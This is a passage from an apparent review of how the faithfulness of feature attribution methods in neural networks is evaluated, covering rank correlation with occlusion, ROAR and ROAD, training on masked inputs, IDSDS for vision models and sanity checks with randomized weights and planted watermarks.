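This condition is the definition of occlusion when n = 1 and the completeness property of integrated gradients when n = K. Subhash and colleagues note that it holds only if the model is locally linear around the input and the baseline. Researchers can still measure how far an attribution falls short, but part of the shortfall may come from the model. If two features interact, no list of separate scores can predict the effect of every set of features.

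### An example from climate science

*Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) compares faithfulness correlation with ROAD on a neural network that predicts the decade of a simulated global temperature map. ROAD replaces up to half of the pixels, most important first, and counts how often the predicted decade stays the same. The paper rescales both scores so that a random explanation gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

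All nine attribution methods had positive scores under ROAD. Under faithfulness correlation, the group that includes plain gradients and their smoothed variants had negative scores, which means these methods did worse than random explanations. Bommer and colleagues explain that a gradient shows what happens when a pixel's value increases, but the effect of masking depends on the difference between the pixel's value and its replacement.

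A linear model shows the problem. If pixel i has weight wᵢ and value xᵢ, replacing it with b lowers the output by

$$\Delta_i = w_i(x_i-b)$$

The gradient is wᵢ. If the weight is 2, the value is −1 (colder than average) and the replacement b is 0, masking raises the output by 2, although the gradient is positive. If b is higher than most of the pixel values, most drops have the opposite sign from the gradients, and the correlation tends to be negative. Multiplying the gradient by the input fixes this when b = 0, and methods that do so were among the best on both tests.

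A low correlation can therefore mean that an attribution correctly measures something other than the change in confidence. Gradients describe this linear model perfectly when the changes to the input are small.

Bommer and colleagues also compared explanations of this network with those of a convolutional network that performed similarly. They measured faithfulness only with ROAD in that comparison, so their results don't show whether the correlation is fair across models.

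### Redundant features and ties

Masking one feature at a time reveals little about features that can replace one another. In the OR model from earlier, where either feature of a pair is enough, masking one feature never changes the output. All four confidence drops are zero, so they give no ranking to compare with the attribution. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* states the general requirement that both sides of a faithfulness correlation vary.

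The table gives the rank correlations for several toy models whose features are all present. Tied features each get the average of the ranks they share, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the ranks.

| Model | Attribution | Drops from single masks | ρ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | Weights | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.7(x₁ ∧ x₂) + 0.3(x₃ ∧ x₄) | Shapley: 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 |
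| 0.7(x₁ ∨ x₂) + 0.3(x₃ ∨ x₄) | Shapley: 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Undefined |
| 0.7(x₁ ∨ x₂) + 0.3x₃ | Shapley: 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 0, 0, 0.3 | −1 |

The AND and OR models have the same Shapley values, but ρ is perfect for one and undefined for the other. In the last model, Shapley values get the worst possible score. Masking x₁ or x₂ alone has no effect, so masking x₃ causes the largest drop in confidence, although x₁ and x₂ together contribute more than twice as much as x₃.

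Software can return a number even when ρ is undefined. The shortcut formula for ρ assumes there are no ties, so if all the drops are equal and each feature gets the average rank, it gives 0.5 for any attribution without ties. A program that breaks ties by feature order could return any value from −1 to 1.

Leaving out the inputs where ρ is undefined would test each model on different texts. Scoring them as zero would penalize models that recognize several sufficient pieces of evidence, much as fidelity penalizes models whose predictions never flip. A fair report would at least list the share of undefined scores for each model and compare ρ on the texts where it is defined for both models.

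Exact ties are probably rare in real classifiers because masking a word usually changes the output a little, but the ranks may then reflect tiny, accidental differences. In the film-review phrase that Crothers and colleagues masked, replacing "beautiful" alone lowered confidence by only 1.5 points, while replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" together lowered it by 27.4 points. A test that masks one word at a time can't detect most of that effect.

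### Long and short texts

A long text may contain a few important words and many that hardly matter. Spearman's ρ gives the order of the unimportant words a great deal of influence simply because there are so many of them. Suppose that m of the K words have tiny drops in an accidental order, and that the attribution puts all the other words first and in the right order. If its order for the m unimportant words is random, the expected correlation is

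$$\mathbb{E}[\rho] = 1-\frac{m(m^2-1)}{K(K^2-1)}$$

For a text of 100 words, this gives 0.88 if the model relies on 50 of them and 0.14 if it relies on 5. The attribution finds every important word in both cases, yet the model that relies on fewer words gets a much lower score. AOPC had the opposite bias in the earlier example with two weighted sums, where the model that put most of its weight on one feature scored higher.

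An attribution could even get a high score while ranking the five important words last. If it kept the correct order within those five and within the rest, ρ would be 0.71. This case is artificial, but it shows that ρ alone is a poor measure of whether someone reading the top of the list would learn which words mattered.

One alternative is top-k intersection, which counts how many features appear among the first k in both rankings. With k = 5, the useful attribution would score five out of five and the misleading one zero. But the evaluator has to choose k, and the right value may differ between models. Pearson correlation also gives less weight to tiny differences, but it is more sensitive to how the output is scaled.

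Unfamiliar input is a bigger concern with short texts. An average SST-2 review has 12 tokens, so one mask covers about 8% of it. Two masks were enough to move these reviews far from the original data, and Crothers and colleagues didn't report the effect of one.

Rankings of short texts are also more likely to agree strongly by chance. For random rankings without ties, the standard deviation of ρ is 1/√(K − 1), or about 0.30 for 12 tokens and 0.10 for 97. With only four features, one random ranking in six reaches 0.8 or more. Averaging over 200 reviews of 12 tokens would reduce the random error to about 0.02, but it wouldn't remove the effect of a systematic reaction to masks.

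The models may also split the same text into different tokens, as BERT and RoBERTa do with rare words, so K and the amount of text a single mask hides can change with the model. For a fair comparison, experimenters should mask whole words and add up the attributions of each word's fragments.

### Does one explanation validate another?

The confidence drops used as the standard are occlusion scores, so occlusion always gets ρ = 1 when the correlation is defined, and any other method scores well to the extent that it ranks features as occlusion does. Crothers and colleagues raise this objection themselves in the revised version of their paper, worrying about "simply validating one explanation by using another". Ju and colleagues, in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2022), also criticize using one attribution method as the ground truth for another.

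Zhou and Shah advise using the best-scoring ranking as the explanation. This would be easy here, because the K + 1 runs required for the test already produce that ranking.

Masking groups of features doesn't escape the objection. *Navigating Disagreement* shows this with a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed for choosing the reasons given to people who are denied credit. The procedure uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among m factors, then names the k factors with the largest shares. *Navigating Disagreement* gives a version of faithfulness correlation that ranks all possible lists of k factors in exactly the same way. It replaces groups D of factors with the reference values, and chooses each group with probability

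$$\kappa(D) \propto \frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

With four factors, about 36% of the groups contain one factor, 27% contain two and 36% contain three. The score is the correlation between the change in the applicant's score and the fraction of the named factors that the group contains.

In the model 0.7(x₁ ∨ x₂) + 0.3x₃, either x₁ or x₂ is a better single reason than x₃ under this test, but x₃ ranks first when features are masked one at a time. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the choice of masked inputs. Subhash and colleagues point out a similar case in which LIME is optimal for infidelity, the squared error when attributions are used to predict the effects of random changes to the input.

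The objection is weaker if the attribution is meant to predict the effects of masking single features. *Navigating Disagreement* emphasizes that an attribution has no fixed meaning. One person may read it as a prediction about masking each feature, another as a ranking, and a third as a way to select a few important features. If someone wants to know which single missing word would lower confidence most, the confidence drops are facts about the model, so it is reasonable to check an attribution against them.

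Someone who has measured the confidence drops could use them directly as attribution scores. A separate attribution method is useful mainly if it takes less compute, as plain gradients do, or if there are too many features to mask one by one. Rank correlation then measures how well the method approximates the drops, which is useful to know but doesn't establish that the drops are a good explanation.

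When occlusion is the attribution method, the circularity makes all models tie at ρ = 1, no matter how they combine their features.

### How similar is this to integrated gradients?

In the first version of their paper, Crothers and colleagues remark that the proposed test resembles the calculation of integrated gradients. Both measure how the output changes relative to an input that stands for missing features. For a linear model with weights wᵢ, and with the same baseline value x′ᵢ used for masking, they give identical results:

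$$\text{IG}_i = w_i(x_i-x'_i)=\Delta_i$$

The same is true of any additive model, in which each feature makes its own contribution regardless of the others, even if that contribution isn't linear. The two methods can differ when features interact. Take

$$f(x)=x_1x_2+0.6x_3$$

at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. Masking x₁ or x₂ removes the whole product, so the drops are 1, 1 and 0.6. Integrated gradients divides the product equally between x₁ and x₂ and gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The feature with the smallest drop has the highest attribution, and ρ = −1.

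The inputs also differ, because integrated gradients changes all the features together instead of one at a time. Crothers and colleagues used a zero baseline and an unknown-word token, so the rankings could differ even for an additive model if the difference between the two replacements depends on the word's position.

If the baselines match, differences between two models in the rank correlation of integrated gradients with confidence changes reflect the models more than the explanations. Additive models get a perfect score, and lower scores indicate interactions between features. Someone might reasonably prefer a model with fewer interactions because a list of separate scores describes it better. But integrated gradients can be computed exactly as defined on both models and still score 1 on one and −1 on the other.

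### From a possible solution to a warning

The two versions of the paper end quite differently. In the first, Crothers and colleagues say that rank correlation "may be one such approach" to comparing faithfulness across models, with the reservation that it resembles integrated gradients.

In the revision, they call such approaches "axiomatic and well-principled" but no longer present them as a possible solution. The resemblance is now the main concern, and it extends to explanation methods in general, such as integrated gradients. They suggest that future work could narrow down when such comparisons are reasonable. Neither version reports any rank correlations, so the change of emphasis comes from further thought about the idea, not from a failed experiment.

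The toy models suggest that single masks are most informative when features contribute separately, because the effect of masking one feature then doesn't depend on which others are present. But in an additive model, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give the same scores if they use the same baseline, so the test is most trustworthy where it can't distinguish between these three methods.

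## Can models be trained so that masked inputs are familiar to them?

Masking one feature at a time keeps an input close to the original, but a classifier that has never seen a masked feature may still react to one arbitrarily. Another option is to train the classifier on inputs with masked features, as Hase and colleagues did in their counterfactual training. Other researchers have tried versions that differ in how they choose the training masks and how many models they train.

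### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average color. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
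3. Train five new networks from random starting weights on each altered dataset.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop means a better attribution.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 0.5% of them correctly. A ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for one trained and tested on intact images. Most of the ordinary model's drop in accuracy therefore came from its unfamiliarity with masked images, which is why retraining matters.

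Under ROAR, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of gradients that blocks negative signals) did no better than a random ranking on any of three image datasets. They also did no better than a filter that marks edges. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the results, and VarGrad takes their variance.

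Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the attributions come from the original network, not the retrained ones, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either those pixels weren't useful to the network or other pixels carry the same information. In the toy film reviews where "superb" and "wonderful" always appear together, an attribution could correctly show that a model relies only on "superb". ROAR wouldn't reward that attribution, because the retrained model can use "wonderful" instead.

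Retraining can also hide features that the original model did use. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model to a dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which carry information about the label. They then removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as a failure of the ordinary test. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 were gone. But removing a feature changes a linear model's output only if the model gives that feature some weight, so the original model must have used the uninformative features.

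It had a good reason to use them, because all 16 features contain the same noise. A version with three features shows how this works. Let z be the signal that determines the label and η the noise:

$$x_1 = 0.1z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = 0.2z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

The third feature contains no information about z, but the model 5(x₂ − x₃) uses it to cancel the noise and recover z exactly. If we set x₃ to zero, the output becomes z + 5η, which is mostly noise. A retrained model can recover z again by using 10(x₂ − x₁), so ROAR would rate x₃ as unimportant. That is correct for the data, but the original model relies on x₃. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a model chose one class over another, draws the same distinction. It describes AOPC as a measure of one particular model, and ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

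### Recomputing the attribution for text

In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", so a retrained classifier can still classify the sentiment correctly. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this redundancy with Recursive ROAR, which masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the classifier, computes new attributions with it, and masks another 10%. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly, so the next round will mask it too.

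They summarize the result in one number, RACU (relative area between curves). Let b be the performance after random masking, p the performance after masking by attribution, and b₁₀₀ the performance with everything masked. With each averaged over all masking levels,

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\bar b - \bar p}{\bar b - b_{100}}$$

If random masking leaves an average accuracy of 70%, masking guided by the attribution leaves 62%, and a fully masked text leaves 50%, the score is 8/20, or 40%. A score of zero means the attribution is no better than random. Madsen and colleagues intended the score for comparisons across papers, models and tasks, and used it on RoBERTa and on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time.

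| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 18.7 | 50.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SST (short film reviews) | 7.6 | 26.1 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-3 (synthetic questions) | 73.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

On SNLI, integrated gradients is the best method for RoBERTa but worse than random for the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. The figures show that a method can be useful on one architecture and useless on another, which is a weaker claim than a ranking of the two architectures.

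RACU is a weaker correction than normalized AOPC. A score of 100% would require performance to collapse at the first mask. This is impossible if the evidence is spread over many words, so two perfect attributions can still get different scores. The retrained classifiers may also differ in how well they learn from damaged text. Madsen and colleagues state that their method evaluates an architecture and cannot evaluate a specific trained model.

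### Masks that give away the answer

They also noticed that performance sometimes rose as they masked more words. Suppose an attribution picks out "bad" in negative reviews, and the experimenter masks it there. Any review that still contains "bad" must then be positive. A retrained classifier can learn this rule and perform better, which gives the attribution a worse score even though it picked out the right word.

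*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) studies the same leak in images. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. Masking the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest removes the object but leaves a gray hole. The retrained network infers the answer from the hole's position, so accuracy stays at 100% and the attribution looks worthless under ROAR.

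They describe the leak with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask, which the third can cancel. A gray fill makes the mask visible in the image, so the third term is zero and the mask's information stays in the total. In the left-or-right task, the mask provides the full bit needed to answer, and the remaining pixels add nothing.

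To measure how much masks leak about an image's class, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. This leak may partly explain why several methods did worse than random under ROAR, since random masks cannot reveal the class.

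Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides which pixels are missing. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbors, counting direct neighbors twice as much as diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. When neighboring pixels are also missing, it solves for all of them together. The table gives the rank correlation between orderings of eight attribution methods under different versions of the test.

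| Orderings compared | Fixed color | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first vs. least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first vs. least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs. without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs. without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, the methods ranked almost the same with or without retraining, so Rong and colleagues stopped retraining. Evaluating one method then took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. But this brings back the original problem for comparing models, because ROAD again measures how a network responds to altered images it never saw in training. The agreement in the table is between rankings of methods on one network, so it doesn't show that two networks would respond alike.

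Retraining and better fills also leave in place a bias toward smooth attribution maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing alone improved an attribution map's ROAR result on CIFAR-10 enough to match the best methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, with a new workshop version in 2026) reports a persistent bias toward blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD. A model with naturally smoother attributions might therefore look better for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

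### Training on random masks

The leak arises because the training masks come from the attributions. Masks drawn at random, independently of the image and its class, carry no information about the class. They also let the experimenter train one network and use it to test every attribution method.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, took this approach with EVAL-X to check methods that train two networks together, one to select a few important features and another to predict the class from them. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. The first network had recognized the digit and used the pixel's position as a code for the answer. ROAR could miss this, because its retrained network can learn the code too.

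EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being masked. The evaluator is not trained on the methods' selections, so it cannot learn to infer the label from which pixels a method selected. The table shows the accuracy of each method's own predictor and of the evaluator on the same selected pixels.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
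|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. REAL-X is the researchers' own method and trains its predictor the same way as the evaluator, which gives it an advantage in this test. In a separate study, two radiologists compared the regions the four methods selected in 50 chest X-rays and ranked REAL-X first almost every time. That supports the plausibility of REAL-X's selections, but the radiologists could not judge whether those selections were faithful to a model.

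EVAL-X scores all selections with the same evaluator, which puts them on one scale. But that evaluator is trained to predict the correct label from the visible features. If two hospitals use different diagnostic models, EVAL-X can therefore show which selections contain more evidence of disease, but not whether either model used that evidence.

### Using the masked model itself

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) avoid the need for a separate evaluator by training the classifier itself on masked inputs and proposing that people deploy that classifier. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of tokens at random. Language models like RoBERTa were already pretrained with mask tokens, but usually at a rate of only 12% or 15%,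 and fine-tuning without masks may make them worse at handling these tokens.

Madsen and colleagues then test whether masked texts are still unfamiliar to the network. They use a statistical method called MaSF, which records how the network's internal values are distributed over randomly masked validation texts. For each test text masked according to an attribution, MaSF estimates how probable such values would be if the text came from the same distribution. They point out that this kind of test can reveal a mismatch but cannot prove that there is none. Random masking also cannot cover every case. A text of 100 tokens has about 17 trillion possible sets of 10 masked tokens, so the network must generalize from the few it has seen.

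Faithfulness is then measured as the gap between performance under random masking and under masking by attribution, with attributions recomputed after each step as in Recursive ROAR. Madsen and colleagues applied this to two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets. Methods that use masking, such as occlusion, were generally more faithful than gradient-based methods, as one would expect from a test that also masks tokens. Still, the design fully answers one objection to ROAR, because the model tested is the model in use, as long as its owner agrees to train it this way.

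*F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes on random masks and limits how much of an input the test may mask. To check the metric, the paper made an attribution method progressively worse by adding random changes, so the correct order of the versions was known in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this order more reliably than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. The check assumes that the original method was good, because noise cannot worsen an attribution that is no better than random. It also ranks methods on a single model, so a metric could pass it and still be unfair to one of two models being compared.

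### A score for comparing vision models

The design closest to what Crothers and colleagues had in mind comes from computer vision. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, combine single-feature deletion, rank correlation and training on masks, and they explicitly aim to compare models. Their in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS, works like this:

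1. Divide each image into 16 equal patches.
2. Fine-tune the network for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). In half of the training images, replace one random patch with zeros.
3. For each test image, delete each patch in turn and record the drop in the raw score of the correct class.
4. Compute an attribution for the intact image and add up its values within each patch.
5. Compute Spearman's correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and average it over all test images.

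In both training and testing, images appear either intact or with one of 16 patches missing, in the same proportions. The masks don't depend on the attribution, so one fine-tuned network works for every method and the masks contain no information about the class. The score uses only ranks, so a model cannot improve it just by becoming more or less confident.

This last argument still has one gap. Adding the same number to every class's raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that number depends on which patch is missing, it can change the order of the drops in raw score. Two networks with identical probabilities on every image could therefore get different scores. Hesse and colleagues don't discuss this case, and it may not matter in practice.

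They evaluated 23 methods, including two designed for vision transformers and two networks designed to produce explanations of their own outputs. The table shows some of the results and the scores from the same test without fine-tuning. All the ordinary methods explain a ResNet-50.

| Method | Without fine-tuning | IDSDS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients, random-valued baseline | 0.261 | 0.255 |
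| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.208 | 0.196 |
| RISE (averages over many random masks) | 0.192 | 0.131 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared integrated gradients | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| SmoothGrad integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.049 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 (explains itself) | – | 0.314 |
| BagNet-33 (explains itself) | – | 0.797 |

The two orderings of methods are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but fine-tuning moved integrated gradients with a random-valued baseline ahead of Grad-CAM. Even integrated gradients with this baseline scored only about 0.25. Taking absolute values, which many researchers do by default, lowered the scores of the better methods.

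Hesse and colleagues then compared networks. They say that a change in design improves a network's "attribution correctness" if it raises the scores of most methods, and they admit that this wording is slightly imprecise. The main findings were:

- Most methods scored higher on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, than on ResNet-50, and lowest on the vision transformer ViT-B/16.
- Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and also when a ResNet-50 became wider.
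- Scores rose after the removal of batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, and rose further for almost all methods after the removal of the constants that each layer adds.
- More accurate networks tended to have lower best scores.

They present the last finding as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

These results have another possible explanation. BagNet-33 classifies small pieces of an image separately and averages the results, so its output is close to a sum of contributions from patches. As with the toy models earlier, rank correlation with single deletions favors models that add up their features. A deeper network or a transformer combines distant parts of the image more freely, and no list of 16 numbers can fully describe such combinations. The trade-off may therefore be between accuracy and how nearly a network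 works patch by patch, which is different from saying that integrated gradients describes one network less faithfully than another.

Hesse and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that the only exact explanation of a network is the network itself, so any useful explanation must simplify, and no single degree of simplification is correct. They choose to simplify by treating patches as independent. Their argument is a fair defense of the score as a definition, but rank correlation is still circular, because occlusion would score a perfect 1 on every network.

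The designs in this section also disagree about methods, even though each of them makes masked images more familiar or less conspicuous. Here is how three of them order three versions of integrated gradients:

| Test | Dataset | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | ImageNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | Plain | SmoothGrad |
| Retraining with ROAD's fill | CIFAR-10 | SmoothGrad | Plain | SmoothGrad-Squared |
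| IDSDS | ImageNet | Plain | SmoothGrad-Squared | SmoothGrad |

The two tests use different datasets and networks, so their results aren't strictly comparable. But a different method ranks first in each, so making masked inputs familiar to the model evidently isn't enough to determine which attribution is right. ROAR measures what a new network can learn without the highest-ranked pixels, and IDSDS measures how removing a single patch changes one network's output.

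### Is the fine-tuned network the same network?

IDSDS scores the network after fine-tuning, so Hesse and colleagues checked how much fine-tuning had changed it. Accuracy on intact images hardly changed for most networks, but accuracy rose substantially on images missing the patch whose removal did the most damage.

| Network | Intact images, before → after | Worst patch missing, before → after |
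|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 → 76.9 | 41.9 → 54.0 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 → 72.1 | 36.4 → 46.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4 → 82.7 | 57.9 → 64.6 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 75.8 | 34.1 → 38.3 |
| BagNet-33 | 64.2 → 68.4 | 47.4 → 55.2 |

Hesse and colleagues also compared each network's confidence in the correct class before and after fine-tuning. The average difference was 0.049 for ResNet-50 and 0.028 for VGG-16, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and the original VGG-16. The Grad-CAM maps also changed little, and a random sample of internal channels responded to much the same images. They take these results as strong evidence that the fine-tuned networks use very similar features to the originals.

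I would make a weaker claim from the same numbers, which is that fine-tuning changed ResNet-50's confidence by more than a third of the difference in confidence between two architectures.

BagNet-33, which has by far the highest IDSDS, also gained four points of accuracy on intact images, more than any other network in the table. These changes make it risky to apply the scores to the original networks, though they don't invalidate the scores themselves.

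The check on random seeds is also limited. Five fine-tuned ResNet-50s gave almost identical rankings of the methods, with correlations of at least 0.996. But Hesse and colleagues start fine-tuning from existing pretrained weights, so the seeds affected only the last stage of training. The experiment therefore doesn't address Crothers and colleagues' concern about networks that differ from the beginning.

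Like counterfactual training, these designs do little to help explain a decision that an ordinary model has already made. Deploying the masked model instead helps only with future decisions.

### True to the model or true to the data

Even an owner who deploys the masked model has to accept a change in what the scores mean. Researchers who work on Shapley values have argued about a closely related choice for years. To compute Shapley values, one needs the model's output when only a set S of features is known, and there are two common definitions:

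$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The interventional version, on the left, draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the conditional version draws them from cases that match the known ones. Suppose that half of the toy reviews contain both "superb" and "wonderful", half contain neither, and the model uses only "superb".

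| Words known to be present | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "superb" | 1 | 1 |
| "wonderful" | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of "superb"** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Shapley value of "wonderful"** | 0 | 0.25 |

The interventional values correctly give "wonderful" no credit, but computing them requires showing the model "wonderful" without "superb", which never happens in the data. The conditional values avoid such inputs but give half the credit to "wonderful", which the model ignores. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), which gave the two options these names, argues from two applications that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on the purpose. One application, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes it, concerns gene expression in patients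 with a blood cancer, where the conditional values identified more of the true underlying variables.

Researchers disagree about whether to use conditional or interventional values. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all uses, because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management, because interventional values can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies serious problems with both, because conditional values require an additional model of how the features relate to one another and interventional values bring back the out-of-distribution problem.

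Training a model on masked inputs pushes it toward predicting the label conditional on the visible features. Jethani and colleagues show that an evaluator trained on random masks would, at its best, output the true probability of each label given those features. The same reasoning applies to a classifier trained this way. In the toy reviews, it would learn to output 1, meaning "positive", whenever it sees either word, even alone.

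Training models on masked inputs would make them comparable, but it could also erase differences in how they use words. The two weighted sums from the earlier example relied on "superb" to different degrees before such training. If both models became flexible enough to learn the masked reviews perfectly, they would give the same output for every masked review, and any difference in their scores would come from the attributions. Those attributions would then be judged against a fact about the reviews. Masking either word alone would no longer change the output, so a score based on single deletions would be undefined.

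No test that uses only familiar inputs can distinguish models that agree on every complete review, even if they use the words differently. To distinguish them by their outputs, we need inputs that the original data never contained.

Real networks are far from this extreme. Even after fine-tuning, removing the patch that mattered most lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 23 points. The drop was 34 points before fine-tuning, so the network had learned to get more out of the remaining patches. Hesse and colleagues could measure the extent of this change by comparing the drops for the same patches before and after fine-tuning. If the order of the patches stayed the same, the IDSDS would still describe the original network fairly well. They instead report how the ranking of methods changed, but that ranking can stay the same even when the order of the patches changes.

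## Can planted ground truth tell a faulty method from a faulty model?

A bad masking score can mean that an attribution describes the model poorly, or that it accurately describes a model that reacts strangely to masked inputs. Telling these apart requires knowing which features the model actually uses, so some researchers build test cases where they know this in advance. This approach is called planted ground truth.

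The experimenter changes the data, the model or the method and keeps the other two fixed. For example, if replacing a network's weights with random numbers leaves the attribution unchanged, the method must be ignoring the model. Similarly, if some images can be classified correctly only by their watermark, and an accurate model's attribution highlights something else, the method is at fault.

### Random weights and random labels

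Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomized the weights of trained image classifiers, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the new attribution with the original at each stage. Gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, barely changed even when every weight was random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model.

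If guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for a trained network and one with random weights, it presumably also gives similar maps for two trained networks of the same design. Any difference in the two networks' masking scores would then come mostly from how they respond to masks.

For integrated gradients, the rank correlation with the original attribution fell to zero almost as soon as the last layers were randomized, but it stayed high when the signs were ignored, and the outline of a bird remained visible. Each pixel's score is proportional to its distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, the background of a handwritten digit therefore scores zero whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit remains visible. A pixel that equals its baseline value can't change any network's output relative to that baseline, so the similarity between the two maps can reflect something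 true of both networks rather than an error in the method.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. These networks do no better than chance on new images. Gradients and Grad-CAM again changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit.

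Passing these tests shows only that a method is sensitive to the weights or labels. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would produce meaningless scores but still pass both tests, because any change in the weights would change the scores completely. Adebayo and colleagues present the tests as a way to rule out methods for particular purposes, not as a verdict on existing methods.

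### Data that force a model to use a feature

To show that an attribution is right, the experimenter has to know what the model uses. If every image of one class gets a watermark, the model can still recognize the original subject, so the experimenter can't assume it uses the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, checked an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A model trained on it could classify the images from the background alone or from the animal alone, so nobody could say which a correct attribution should highlight.

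Their solution is to make the original content less useful. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, which limits the expected accuracy of any two-class model that ignores the watermark to

$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r)$$

With r = 0.5, the labels are coin flips. The researchers then add a watermark to every image whose new label is positive. If a model gets 95% of 200 test images right, it must be using the watermark, because the chance of doing so by guessing is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

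They score an attribution by the share of its total size that falls within the altered region F:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

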